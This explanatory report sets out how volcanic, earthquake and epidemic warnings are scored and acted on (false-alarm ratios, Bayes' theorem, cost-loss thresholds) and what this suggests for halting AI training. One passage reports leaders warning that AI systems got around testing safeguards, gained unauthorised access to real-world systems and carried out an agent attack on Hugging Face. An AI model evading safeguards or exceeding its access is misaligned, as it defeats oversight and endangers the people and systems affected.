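# Acting on early warning signs: what volcanic, seismic and epidemic alerts teach about halting AI training

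## Warning signs, false alarms and the question for AI training

Officials who respond to volcanoes, earthquakes and epidemics often have to decide whether to act before anyone knows a disaster is coming. They have only warning signs, which are sometimes false alarms. Acting immediately may mean evacuating a town unnecessarily, but by the time they have proof, it may be too late to help. Governments would face a similar decision if they ever agreed to halt advanced AI training when early evidence of danger appeared, and they have far less experience making that decision for AI.

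Authorities sometimes issue warnings on very thin evidence. On 20 April 2026 a magnitude 7.7 earthquake struck off Sanriku, in northeastern Japan. That night the Japan Meteorological Agency and the Cabinet Office warned that a still larger one might follow. An official put the chance of a magnitude 8 or above within the week at around 1%, according to News On Japan's *Japan Gov't Warns of Possible Megaquake*. On that basis, the agencies asked residents of 182 municipalities to be ready to evacuate immediately. The larger earthquake did not come, and the agencies lifted the advisory after a week, according to Jiji Press' *Quake Advisory Lifted 1 Week after Major Temblor off Northeastern Japan*. The advisory was a fairly small burden on residents, who had to be ready to leave but did not have to go. Evacuating seven prefectures on a 1% chance would have been much harder to defend.

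The first Sanriku earthquake was a precursor signal, an observable sign that tends to come before a dangerous event. Lead time is the time between a usable warning and the event. A pattern that scientists recognise only after the event is not a usable warning, because it gives nobody time to act.

The third basic term, base rate, means how often the dangerous event happens in a given period, before taking any warning sign into account. The US Geological Survey (USGS) puts the base rate for an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more on the southernmost San Andreas Fault in California at about 1 in 10,000 in a typical week. USGS's *Salton Sea Earthquake Activity Returns to Normal Levels* (2020) reports that a swarm, a burst of small earthquakes close together, began about eight miles from the end of the fault on 10 August 2020. USGS raised its estimate for the coming week to about 1%, which was a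 hundred times the base rate but still meant about a 99% chance that no such earthquake would happen. Two days later the estimate was about 1 in 1,000, and by 14 August it was back at 1 in 10,000. No earthquake in the swarm was above magnitude 4.6.

### Four outcomes and two error rates

A decision to warn or stay silent has four possible outcomes. A warning followed by the event is a correct alarm, a warning followed by no event is a false alarm, an event without a warning is a miss, and silence followed by no event is a correct silence. Forecasters count these outcomes in a grid called a contingency table. Newcastle University's *Contingency Table* sets out the grid for floods, and *What is a contingency table?*, from EUMeTrain, a European training programme for meteorologists, does so for weather in general.

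Here is such a grid with made-up counts. Suppose officials watch a hazard for 1,000 weeks and issue a warning each time a certain sign appears.

| | Event follows | No event follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | 8 (correct alarms) | 50 (false alarms) | 58 |
| **No warning** | 2 (misses) | 940 (correct silences) | 942 |
| **Total** | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The sign's error rate can be measured in two ways. Of the 58 warnings, 50 were false alarms, so the false-alarm ratio is 50/58, or 86%. Those 50 were spread over 990 harmless weeks, so the false-positive rate is 50/990, or about 5%. Both figures are correct, and defenders and critics of the warning system could each quote the one that suits them, but someone deciding whether to evacuate after a warning needs the 86%.

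Experts also mix the two up. The grid's users usually call the false-positive rate the "false alarm rate", which is easy to confuse with the false-alarm *ratio* because the names differ by one word and both shorten to FAR. *Corrigendum: False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), in the journal *Weather and Forecasting*, corrects an earlier paper in which the same researchers had used the wrong name. They also surveyed American Meteorological Society journals from 2001 to 2007 and found that 10 of the 26 articles using the terms did so inconsistently with the accepted definitions.

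The gap between the two numbers depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose the sign still appears before 80% of events and in 5% of harmless weeks, but the event is as rare as a great earthquake on the southern San Andreas, 1 week in 10,000. Over 100,000 weeks, there would be 10 events and 8 correct alarms, against about 5,000 false ones, which raises the false-alarm ratio above 99.8%. So a sign that looks impressive in a laboratory or a case study can be nearly useless for a very rare disaster, unless people can respond to it with little expense or disruption.

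Officials can always lower the false-alarm ratio by warning less often. EUMeTrain's *False Alarm Ratio (FAR), Post AGreement (PAG) and False alarm rate (F)* points out that the ratio does not count events they fail to warn about. An agency criticized only for false alarms can therefore improve its record by issuing fewer warnings, until it fails to warn of a serious event.

"False alarm" also covers both alerts sent in error and sound warnings after which the feared event does not happen. In October 2026 Japan's weather agency sent alerts of a magnitude 9.9 earthquake to millions of phones and then retracted them. The real earthquake, near Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula, had a magnitude of 6.9, according to CNA's *Japan retracts mistaken magnitude 9.9 quake alert* (2026). Better equipment or software might prevent the next such error. The April advisory was a false alarm only in the sense that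 the feared event did not follow. If the official's 1% was right, about 99 in 100 such advisories will end that way even when everyone does their job properly. Measured error rates for warning systems vary considerably between hazards, as do the signs the systems rely on.

### Signs and lead times in the three fields

Volcanoes give the most warning signs. Rising magma normally sets off small earthquakes, and it can also swell the ground and change the gases that escape at the surface. According to USGS's *How can we tell when a volcano will erupt?*, such signs can last for weeks, months or even years before an eruption, or subside without one. Campi Flegrei in Italy has shown unrest for over 60 years. Steam-blast eruptions can come with little or no warning. Signs can also appear at different times before the same eruption. Before the explosion at Stromboli, Italy, that killed a hiker on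 3 July 2019, carbon dioxide levels had been rising for nearly a year and unusual seismic signals had been present for a month, but the summit swelled rapidly only in the last 12 minutes. Stix, de Moor and Aiuppa (2025) give this timeline in *Understanding and forecasting sudden explosive eruptions*, which examines six recent sudden eruptions, five of which nobody had forecast. Some of the signs they describe could be interpreted only later. At Whakaari in New Zealand, the intervals between bursts of ground tremor shrank steadily before the deadly eruption of December 2019, and a retrospective calculation from that trend gives the time of the eruption to within about 10 hours. Mount Agung in Bali posed the opposite problem in 2017, when the eruption came two months after the earthquakes peaked. *The 2017–19 activity at Mount Agung in Bali (Indonesia)* notes that the delay affected the experts'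 group forecasts.

The main warning sign of an earthquake is other earthquakes, either a swarm of small shocks or a single larger one, but it is a weak sign. USGS's *What is the probability that an earthquake is a foreshock* estimates that about 5% of earthquakes worldwide are followed within a week by a larger one nearby. Nothing distinguishes that 5% at the time. Japan had a magnitude 7.3 earthquake two days before the magnitude 9.1 disaster of 2011, and USGS explains in its guide to aftershock forecasts that the first counted as the main shock until the second struck. Two days is also a relatively long gap, since in southern California the larger earthquake is most likely to come within the first hour, according to *Foreshocks and time-dependent earthquake hazard assessment in southern California* (1985). About half of California's biggest earthquakes had no foreshocks, according to an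 older USGS answer preserved in the American Geosciences Institute's *What is the probability that an earthquake is a foreshock*. The "early warning" that reaches phones is different, since agencies send it only after an earthquake has started, and it gives only seconds of notice.

The first sign of an epidemic is typically a cluster of patients in one place with similar symptoms, for which the usual tests find no cause. Because these cases are already a small part of the disaster, lead time means the time left before the disease spreads too widely to contain. Some of that time has passed before a doctor notices the cluster, because infected people take days to fall ill and longer to reach a hospital. On 31 December 2019 the health authorities in Wuhan, China, reported 27 cases of pneumonia of unknown cause. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency 30 days later,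 when the new coronavirus had already reached other countries. Not every cluster becomes an epidemic, however. In early 1976 a new swine influenza infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one of them. The United States then vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that did not occur.

### The question for AI training

Training produces an AI model by running large amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips, often for months. A training halt is an order or agreement to stop training AI systems above a stated level, for a time or until a condition is met. The level might be an amount of computing power or a measured ability. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, separate restrictions on training from restrictions on inference (running a finished model) and on post-training (modifying it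 further). This distinction matters because stopping training does nothing about a dangerous system that already exists. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) goes much further than a training halt, calling for a global moratorium on developing and deploying dangerous AI, potentially for decades. It says there is too little political will for that, so it also describes an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to shut projects down later if needed.

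One candidate for an early warning sign in AI training is a test result. Barnett and colleagues suggest that authorities define measurable capability levels that trigger a required response. Their example is autonomous replication, the ability of a system to copy itself and keep running without human help. They judge that defining such levels still takes significant work, whereas limits on computing power face no technical hurdle. But computing power is a poor guide to what a system will do.

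Another candidate signal is the behaviour of AI systems. In September 2026 a group of 22 political leaders warned that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). They cited the attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Such an incident is harmful in itself, but it is a precursor signal only if incidents like it tend to come before something much worse. No one can yet fill in the "event follows" column of the grid for a catastrophe that has never happened, and waiting until someone can may defeat the purpose. The UN's scientific panel on AI warned in July that policymakers may not get the evidence they need until it is too late to act, according to Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Bring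 the World Together on AI?* (2026).

As of December 2026, no international body appears to have the power to order a training halt. Companies can stop their own training, as some did in 2026, and governments can pass laws for companies on their own territory. The European Union can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model from its market, but this power covers sales, not training. The 22 leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that would, among other things, bring governments together when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. Their call is not binding and specifies no thresholds, and neither the United States nor China signed it. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) notes that its organisers also chose not to ask for a slowdown or pause.

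The UN has moved no further than that. In late November a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft that would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. The vote was 79 to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions, while *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports 42. The full Assembly takes up the draft in December, but a role in discussion would give the UN no authority over anyone's AI training.

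The United States and China, which lead the field, have a dialogue that covers avoiding misunderstandings, sharing testing practices and alerting each other to serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. President Trump has meanwhile declared that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. Even on autonomous weapons, a narrower subject with a longer diplomatic history, states agreed in November only to keep working on a possible accord until 2028, without committing to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

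Whoever drafts a rule for halting AI training may be able to learn from how the older warning fields organise a decision that will often look wrong afterwards, starting with who gets to make it. Volcanologists' instruments and eruption records will be of no use to them. A halt would require companies and states to give up money and advantage because of a warning sign, without proof. They are unlikely to comply unless they accepted beforehand that the body ordering the halt had the right to do so. The World Health Organization has faced this problem of legitimacy with each emergency it has declared.

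Someone has to decide what officials should be held accountable for. This is hard because even a well-run warning system produces both false alarms and misses, so a bad outcome does not prove bad judgement. Officials will warn constantly if they expect punishment for every miss, and stay silent if they expect it for every false alarm.

Responses can also be staged, with a set of measures from light to severe fixed in advance and stronger evidence required for the more severe ones. In the Salton Sea swarm, the estimated danger fell by a factor of a hundred within four days, and no single measure could have suited both the start and the end of that period. Countries also disagree about what an alert should do. ESKP's *Volcanic Alert Systems* explains that Japan's volcano alert levels come with instructions on evacuation, while those of the United States and New Zealand describe the volcano's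 activity and leave the response to others. An AI rule would likewise have to specify whether crossing a threshold stops the training automatically or only triggers a notice to the people who must then decide.

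## How often warning signs prove wrong

Officials need to know a warning sign's track record before they rely on it. To establish that record, researchers count how often in past cases the event followed the sign and how often it happened without the sign. They first have to settle definitions, such as how long after the sign an event can happen and still count. Volcanoes are a good subject because many observatories publish dated alerts, which researchers can compare with eruption dates.

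*An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises* (Winson, Costa and colleagues, 2014) makes that comparison for 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes in 11 countries between 1990 and 2013. The researchers started with 291 eruptions in 17 countries and discarded those with incomplete records. Italy and Iceland are missing because the researchers could not get their alert data.

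An alert level is a step on a published scale that shows officials and the public how serious the warning signs are. The researchers tracked the alert level for each eruption from 30 days before it started until it ended, and sorted the results into five categories.

| Category | What happened to the alert level | Eruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | It did not rise before or during the eruption | 75 | 39% |
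| Too late | It first rose after the eruption had begun | 76 | 39% |
| Premature | It rose, then fell again before the eruption | 5 | 3% |
| Almost | It rose before the eruption, but not to the highest level | 28 | 14% |
| Timely | It rose in steps and was high enough when the eruption began | 10 | 5% |

Winson and colleagues count alerts rated "almost" or "timely" as appropriate. By that standard, 38 of the 194 eruptions (19.6%) had appropriate alerts, a share they report as 19% and call "disconcertingly low".

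The researchers put alerts with no eruption in a separate category. In these cases, the observatory raised the alert level and later lowered it, and the volcano did not erupt within the next 30 days. About 33% of all alerts were of this kind. They do not regard these alerts as mistakes, because the volcanoes were showing unrest, meaning activity above their normal level. If these alerts also count as appropriate, the share of accurate alerts rises from 19% to 55%.

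Much of that rise occurs because the 19% is a share of eruptions, while the 55% is a share of alerts and so leaves out the 75 eruptions that had no alert. The published percentages imply about 59 alerts without an eruption. Adding the 119 that accompanied one gives 178 alerts, of which 97 were appropriate. Including the 75 missed eruptions lowers the share to 97 of 253, or 38%.

About 102 alerts came before any eruption had begun, and no eruption followed about 59 of them, which gives a false-alarm ratio of about 58%. A resident can use this ratio, but not the percentages above, to judge how likely a raised alert is to be false. The ratio excludes the 76 late alerts because the volcano was already erupting when they were issued.

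The data also leave out episodes in which a volcano showed unrest, the observatory issued no alert and no eruption followed. Winson and colleagues acknowledge this and think there might be a significant number of such episodes. Without a count of these correct decisions not to issue an alert, no recalculation can produce the false-positive rate.

The researchers recommend raising alerts more freely because missed and late alerts outnumber premature ones by 151 to 5 in their data. But that comparison leaves out about 59 alerts that were not followed by an eruption. Once those are included, the advice is good only if a false alarm does much less harm than a missed eruption.

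### Which eruptions are easier to forecast

Observatories did better with larger eruptions. Volcanologists rank eruptions on the Volcanic Explosivity Index (VEI), which runs from 0 to 8. Of the 154 eruptions of VEI 2 or below, 3% had a timely alert, compared with 12% of the 34 eruptions at VEI 3. About 30% of all eruptions of VEI 3 or more had an appropriate alert. Observatories often had nothing to base an alert on for small steam explosions.

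The accuracy of alerts also depends on the type of volcano. Open-vent volcanoes erupt often and release gas continuously, while closed-vent volcanoes can stay quiet for decades or centuries. At a closed vent, magma usually has to break rock on its way up, which produces stronger signals. Alerts were appropriate for 29% of eruptions at closed vents and 15% at open ones. But no eruption followed 42% of the alerts issued at closed vents, compared with 28% at open ones. Magma can rise and stall several times before it reaches the surface, and each rise may look like the start of an eruption.

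Better equipment seems to help. At volcanoes with one or two seismometers nearby, 14% of cases fell into the two best categories. At those with three or four, usually alongside GPS and gas measurements, 43% did. The comparison is rough because the researchers used the latest information on each volcano's equipment and could not trace how it had changed. If an observatory missed an eruption and then bought more seismometers, the miss is counted under the larger network.

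An alert record also reflects the choices of the people issuing the alerts. In 2013 Indonesia's volcano agency kept Sinabung below the highest level even when ash was rising 7 to 10 kilometres, because there was little risk to people on the ground. It waited to raise the alert until the lava dome looked likely to collapse, so that the evacuation would match the danger. That decision may have been sensible, but it could still score poorly in a study of alert levels.

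### How often unrest leads to an eruption

Another approach is to look at the unrest itself instead of the alerts. *Global volcanic unrest in the 21st century* (Phillipson, Sobradelo and Gottsmann, 2013) reviewed reports of unrest at 228 volcanoes from January 2000 to July 2011 and classified 47% of the unrest as leading to an eruption.

Unrest was followed by an eruption at about half of the stratovolcanoes, the steep cones that make up most of the sample, and at about half of the large calderas, which are wide basins left by a collapse. The share was 78% for shield volcanoes, which are broad and gently sloping, but the sample had only 14 of them. (The paper's conclusion describes eruptions after unrest at shield volcanoes as relatively rare, which contradicts its own results.) The median time from the first reported unrest to the eruption was 35 days at stratovolcanoes and 137 days at shield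 volcanoes. It was two days at complex volcanoes, which have several vents or overlapping structures, but that median comes from only three cases.

The true share of volcanic unrest that leads to an eruption is probably below 47%. Phillipson and colleagues warn that observers may report unusual activity less consistently when no eruption soon follows. Episodes that ended without an eruption are therefore more likely to be missing from the data than those that ended in one.

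It can also be unclear whether an episode was a false alarm. Unrest at Rabaul in Papua New Guinea between 1983 and 1985 cost the country more than US$22 million, and the volcano did not erupt until about ten years later. That was a false alarm under a rule that requires an eruption within 30 days, but a resident who moved away for good in 1984 avoided the eruption and might not consider it one.

More recent studies cover single countries or regions, where one agency issued all the alerts. In Alaska the main danger is volcanic ash in the path of aircraft, so an alert seldom leads to an evacuation. Cameron, Prejean and colleagues (2018), in *Alaska Volcano Observatory Alert and Forecasting Timeliness*, found that the observatory gave advance warning of 9 of the 53 eruptions between 1989 and 2017. It forecast 7 of the 21 at volcanoes with a working seismic network and 2 of the 32 at those without.

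Cameron and colleagues examined 31 cases in which the observatory first raised a monitored volcano from green to yellow. In 8 cases an eruption had already started, in 6 one followed, and in the other 17 no eruption was confirmed. Leaving out the 8 late changes gives a false-alarm ratio of 17 in 23, or 74%. Cameron and colleagues themselves list only one false alarm in the whole period, because they reserve the term for a red alert with no eruption.

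Japan's record has a similar ratio. In the preprint *Volcanic warnings based on appropriate evaluations of volcanic activities*, Takagi and Yamasato examined 69 periods of unrest between December 2007 and March 2025. Takagi works for the Japan Meteorological Agency, which issues the warnings. They counted 59 warnings, 14 with an eruption and 45 without, so 76% were false alarms. Another 10 eruptions occurred without a prior warning.

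| Record | Advance warnings with no eruption | Eruptions with an advance warning |
|---|---|---|
| Winson and colleagues, 11 countries | about 59 of 102 (58%) | 38 of 194 (20%) |
| Cameron and colleagues, Alaska | 17 of 23 (74%) | 9 of 53 (17%) |
| Takagi and Yamasato, Japan | 45 of 59 (76%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |

In all three records, most advance warnings were not followed by an eruption. The rows are not strictly comparable, because each study defines a warning differently and the 23 Alaskan warnings come only from volcanoes with seismic monitoring.

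Japan's false alarms are partly the result of policy. Takagi and Yamasato give the example of a volcano where daily earthquakes peaked at 60, 70 and 30 before three past eruptions. The agency would set its warning threshold at 30, even if the volcano had once had 40 earthquakes in a day without erupting. It accepts some false alarms to avoid missing another eruption preceded by so few earthquakes. Most of its warnings also apply only to the area around the crater, so a false alarm usually does fairly little harm.

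### Foreshocks, Haicheng and Tangshan

Earthquake forecasters have a weaker warning sign. The 1985 study of southern California found that about 6% of earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more were followed by a larger one within five days and 10 kilometres, close to USGS's worldwide figure of 5%.

Even those percentages overstate the danger, because an earthquake can be larger than the one before it and still be harmless. In the same study, the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more was below 1% after a magnitude 3 earthquake and about 6.5% after a magnitude 5.

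About half of California's biggest earthquakes had foreshocks, so someone who studied only the big earthquakes might conclude that small shocks are a fairly good warning. They would miss the thousands of small shocks that were not followed by a large earthquake.

Two Chinese earthquakes show how far a single success can mislead. On 4 February 1975, a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck Haicheng, in northeast China. Hundreds of small shocks had shaken the area over the previous few days, and local officials had moved many residents out of their homes before it hit. About 2,000 people died, in a region where most people would normally have been indoors on a winter evening. The evacuation became famous as a successful earthquake prediction.

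Less than 18 months later, on 28 July 1976, an earthquake of similar or slightly greater size destroyed the city of Tangshan before dawn. No comparable run of foreshocks preceded it, and there was no general evacuation. The official death toll was about 242,000.

Haicheng was a correct alarm and Tangshan was a miss, so foreshocks can save lives but can't be relied on to appear. Neither case shows how often alarms are false. To find that out, someone would have to count the other swarms in China that died away. Months of small shocks also came before the deadly L'Aquila earthquake in Italy in 2009, but most swarms there end without a disaster.

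### From a track record to a probability

With a complete track record, officials can work out how likely the danger is once a warning sign has appeared. For example, if a sign appears before 80% of dangerous events and in 10% of harmless periods, and 2% of all periods lead to a dangerous event, then the danger follows the sign about 14% of the time.

Over 1,000 periods, 20 would be dangerous and the sign would appear in 16 of them. It would also appear in 98 of the 980 harmless periods. That makes 114 appearances in total, of which 16 are genuine, so the chance of danger is 16/114, or 14%. The same sum as a formula, known as Bayes' theorem, is:

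P(danger given the sign) = (0.80 × 0.02) / (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) = 0.016 / 0.114 ≈ 14%

The sign is useful because its presence raises the chance of danger to seven times the base rate, and its absence lowers the chance to about 0.5%. But the fact that it appears before 80% of events doesn't mean that the chance of danger is 80% when it appears.

Harmless periods far outnumber dangerous ones, so catching every dangerous event would raise the share of alarms that prove correct only from 14% to 17%. Halving the false-positive rate instead, from 10% to 5%, would raise it to 25%.

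A second sign can help more than either improvement. If it were as good as the first and independent of it, seeing both would raise the chance of danger to 57%. But real signs are rarely independent. Swelling ground and small earthquakes at a volcano can both come from the same rising magma, so someone who treats them as separate evidence will be too confident.

The calculation also needs all three inputs, and published records often lack one. *Towards Improved Forecasting of Volcanic Eruptions* (Caudron, Chardot and colleagues, 2020) describes a study by Páll Einarsson of 21 Icelandic eruptions between 1973 and 2014, all of which had detectable seismic precursors, with lead times from 15 minutes to 13 days. To estimate how likely an eruption is when the next earthquake swarm starts, an official in Iceland would also need to know how often such swarms occur without an eruption.

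### How a track record can mislead

Many track records rest on only a handful of events. In Alaska, the observatory forecast all four magmatic eruptions at monitored volcanoes that had been quiet for more than 15 years. The strong signals at such volcanoes are a good reason to believe that some of this success reflects skill. But a forecaster who was right only half the time would still forecast all four correctly about one time in 16.

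Warning signs with a good record can quickly become unreliable, as they did at Asamayama, one of Japan's most active volcanoes. Between 2000 and 2018 it had five episodes of what Takagi and Yamasato call typical unrest, and eruptions accompanied all five. In August 2019 it erupted twice without the typical signs. The signs then appeared in 2020 and again in 2023, but no eruption followed either time.

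The agency added a new rule in response to the 2019 eruptions. A closer look at the data had shown that one type of small earthquake became rarer and another more common about a week before each eruption, possibly because something had blocked the volcano's conduit. Takagi and Yamasato chose the thresholds by trial and error so that the rule would detect this pattern. The rule would have given 75 hours' warning of the eruption on 7 August.

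The eruption on 25 August did not meet all three of the rule's conditions. It would have fallen under a warning only because the rule keeps the alert in place for 30 days. So the rule effectively has one success, in the data the researchers used to build it. The explanation may well be right, but only future eruptions can test it.

A forecasting record can depend as much on how eruptions are defined as on what the volcano does. Mount Cleveland in Alaska had 12 eruptions between 2005 and 2017 if activity after a 90-day pause counts as a new eruption. The observatory often kept its alert at yellow or orange for months, so counting all 12 could have produced a string of "successful forecasts" simply because the alert was already raised. Cameron and colleagues treated them as a single eruption to avoid this.

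Agencies also revise their criteria, usually after something goes wrong. In 2014 an eruption of Ontakesan in Japan killed 63 people. The agency had not raised the alert level beforehand, and the precursors had been weaker than those before the volcano's previous eruption, in 2007. It then reviewed the criteria for all its volcanoes and published revised versions from 2016. A record covering 2007 to 2025 therefore mixes decisions made under different rules, and may be a poor guide to how the current rules perform.

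Takagi and Yamasato compare two figures that measure different things. The first is their threat score for Japan, which divides the number of correct warnings by the total of correct warnings, false alarms and misses. The score is 14/69, or 0.20, which they describe as consistent with the 19% that Winson and colleagues found. But the 19% is the share of eruptions with an appropriate alert and takes no account of false alarms. The nearest equivalent for Japan is 14 of 24 eruptions, or 58%. When Takagi and Yamasato count days under a warning rather than warnings, the threat score for the same volcanoes drops to 0.14.

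The response to a warning can also distort the record if it prevents the event. Evacuations don't affect whether a volcano erupts or a fault slips, but if health officials isolate the first patients in time, an outbreak may end there, and the record will show a warning with no epidemic. Successful responses therefore make the sign look less reliable, which makes it harder to justify acting on it next time. A halt to AI training that prevented harm would likewise make the warning look false, and the field has no record of earlier warnings and their outcomes.

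The order of events can sometimes show whether a response stopped an outbreak. The swine influenza at Fort Dix in 1976 had stopped spreading months before the United States began mass vaccinations that October. The vaccine cannot have stopped it, so the warning was a false alarm. When officials act early and the disease then disappears, they may never find out what would have happened if they had waited. Comparing faster and slower responses to similar outbreaks can give a rough idea, if there have been enough of them.

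## How likely must the danger be before acting

Officials who know that a danger is 14% likely still have to compare the harm a protective measure would prevent with the expense and disruption it would cause before deciding whether to act. Putting ambulances on standby may be worthwhile at a 1% chance of an eruption, but evacuating a town for three months requires a higher probability.

The cost-loss rule makes this comparison exact. Suppose a measure costs C and would avert a loss of L if the dangerous event happened. Officials who take the measure pay C whatever happens. If they do nothing, they lose L with probability p, which averages out at p × L. Acting is the cheaper choice on average when C is less than p × L, and the two choices break even when C equals p × L. So officials should act when:

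p ≥ C / L

The cost-loss threshold is C/L, where C is the cost of a measure and L is the loss it would avert. A measure that costs €2 million and would avert a loss of €100 million is worth taking if the probability of the danger is at least 2%. An evacuation saves people but not their houses, so L excludes the value of the houses.

A warning sign can change a decision only if it moves the chance of danger across the threshold for acting. In the last section's example, the sign raised that chance from 2% to 14%, and its absence lowered it to 0.5%. The sign therefore matters only for measures with thresholds between 0.5% and 14%. Whether or not it appears, a measure with a threshold of 0.3% is worth taking and one with a threshold of 20% is not.

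### Choosing between several measures

Officials usually have more than two options, and they should take each further step when p is at least the step's added cost divided by the added loss it averts. Here is a made-up example for a town near a volcano, where each measure includes the ones above it.

| Measure | Total cost | Total loss averted in an eruption | Threshold for this step |
|---|---|---|---|
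| Put emergency services on standby | €1 million | €100 million | 1/100 = 1% |
| Move frail residents out | €5 million | €300 million | 4/200 = 2% |
| Evacuate everyone | €50 million | €800 million | 45/500 = 9% |

Evacuating everyone is better than doing nothing once the probability exceeds 50/800, or 6.25%. At 7%, however, moving only the frail residents is better still. That would avert an average of €21 million in losses for €5 million, a gain of €16 million, while evacuating everyone would avert an average of €56 million for €50 million, a gain of €6 million. Full evacuation becomes the best option at 9%.

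This method works when each step has a higher threshold than the one before. If a later step has a lower threshold, officials should treat the two as a single step.

### A 10% threshold at Vesuvius

An evacuation costs mostly money and averts mostly deaths, so officials need a common unit before they can divide one by the other. Woo (2008), in *Probabilistic criteria for volcano evacuation decisions*, expressed the threshold in terms of the share of evacuees who would owe their lives to the decision. Marzocchi and Woo (2009), in *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*, give the formula as:

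C / L = R / (E × V)

R is the average economic loss per person from the evacuation, V is what the authorities will pay to save one life, and E is the share of people at risk whom the evacuation would save if the volcano erupted. Population size cancels out because a city twice as big costs twice as much to evacuate and has twice as many lives to save.

For a three-month evacuation around Vesuvius, near Naples, they put R at €8,000, about a quarter of Italy's yearly output per person. They based V on an existing programme in which the authorities offered families €30,000, or about €8,600 per person, to move out of the zone nearest the volcano. Someone living there had roughly a 1% chance of dying in an eruption over the next 40 years. Paying €8,600 to remove a 1% chance of death values a life at €860,000, so they set V at a minimum of €800,000.

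The main threat to life was pyroclastic flows, fast avalanches of hot gas and rock. Simulations suggested that one would cover 10% to 20% of the surrounding area. Some residents would also fail to leave in time, so Marzocchi and Woo set E at 10%. The threshold is therefore 8,000 / (0.10 × 800,000), or 10%.

They observe that 10% is low confidence for a scientist, who may prefer to wait because nobody wants to cause a false alarm. A resident might find even a 5% risk intolerable.

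The formula gives a lower threshold for people whom an eruption is more likely to kill, such as those with breathing or heart problems, and Marzocchi and Woo advise moving them early. But an evacuation can also kill frail people, so C should include those expected deaths. Tanigawa and colleagues reported in *Loss of life after evacuation* (2012) that more than 50 patients died during or soon after the 2011 evacuation around the Fukushima nuclear plant.

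The same reasoning can limit the area to evacuate. Even if a large eruption of Vesuvius were certain, the chance that it would be big enough to threaten the outer zone would be only about 10%. Evacuating that zone could therefore pass the test only if it would save more than 10% of the people there, which Marzocchi and Woo think unlikely.

Officials may also want to wait for the next scientific bulletin, in case the danger subsides. Marzocchi and Woo compare the cost of an unnecessary evacuation with the lives lost if the danger rises and people no longer have time to leave. With a 10% threshold and even odds of the danger rising or falling, they advise evacuating at once if a delay would trap more than another 10% of the population. That advice may be too hasty, because it assumes that an eruption is certain if the danger rises.

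### Thresholds near 1% in Auckland

Auckland, New Zealand, has 1.6 million people and sits on a field of about 53 small volcanoes. Nobody knows where in the field the next eruption will occur. *Short-Term Eruption Forecasting for Crisis Decision-Support in the Auckland Volcanic Field* (2022) tests an evacuation rule on imaginary eruptions. The rule's threshold is 1.43%, based on a cost of NZ$21,500 per person for six months away, a value of NZ$3 million per life and an E of 50%.

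In nearly every scenario, some part of the city passed the threshold after the first day of unrest. All the scenarios ended in an eruption, so they are a poor test of how often districts would be evacuated under the rule when no eruption follows.

The evacuation area also grew as the eruption approached, even though the scientists were getting a better idea of where it would happen. One reason was that the forecasting model always gave half the weight to its original map of likely eruption sites, no matter how many earthquakes occurred elsewhere. Once the chance of an eruption reached about 31%, the map alone was enough to put districts with no nearby earthquakes over the threshold.

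*Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support* (Wild, Bebbington and colleagues, 2023) proposes changing that weighting as a crisis develops. It also redefines the threshold as the chance that a person who stayed in a given place would die, and calculates it for two lengths of evacuation and two values placed on a life.

| Length of evacuation | At NZ$4.46 million per life | At NZ$1.8 million per life |
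|---|---|---|
| Three months | 0.826% | 2.046% |
| One month | 0.275% | 0.682% |

Each threshold is the cost per person divided by the value of a life, which implies a cost of about NZ$36,800 for a three-month evacuation and NZ$12,300 for a one-month evacuation. Using the lower value of life makes the threshold about two and a half times as high. The one-month thresholds are valid only if people can go home after a month, and officials may not know that when they order the evacuation.

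The 10% for Vesuvius was the chance of an eruption, whereas these figures are chances of death, which is why they look much stricter. For Vesuvius, dividing €8,000 by €800,000 gives a 1% chance of death, which falls within the Auckland range.

With thresholds this low, most justified evacuations will be false alarms. Suppose officials evacuate a district when the chance of death there reaches 0.826%, and an eruption would kill half the people it caught. The chance of an eruption reaching the district is then about 1.7%, so about 98 in 100 such evacuations would prove unnecessary. At Vesuvius, the figure would be 9 in 10. The share of false alarms would be lower if the danger jumped well past the threshold before officials could act.

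By this standard, the volcano warnings in the last section were not excessive. An eruption followed 24% of Japan's warnings, so a typical warning justified any measure that cost less than about 24% of the loss it would avert.

### Would evacuating L'Aquila have been worth it?

Three months of small shocks preceded the magnitude 6.3 earthquake that killed 309 people at L'Aquila on 6 April 2009. *When are mitigation actions warranted* (van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi, 2010) combined earthquake forecasts with estimates of deaths and the cost of evacuating. The researchers found that the small shocks had raised the danger, but not enough to justify evacuating even the vulnerable buildings. They concluded that evacuation is rarely cost-effective against earthquakes and that future measures should concentrate on the weakest buildings and those on the poorest soil.

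*Short-term probabilistic earthquake risk assessment considering time-dependent b values* (Gulia, Tormann and colleagues, 2016) reached the opposite conclusion for L'Aquila's weakest buildings. A lower b value means that a greater share of earthquakes are large, and it fell from about 1.0 to 0.66 before the disaster. Including that change raised the estimated chance of a magnitude 6.3 earthquake within a day from about 0.01% in standard models to 0.45%.

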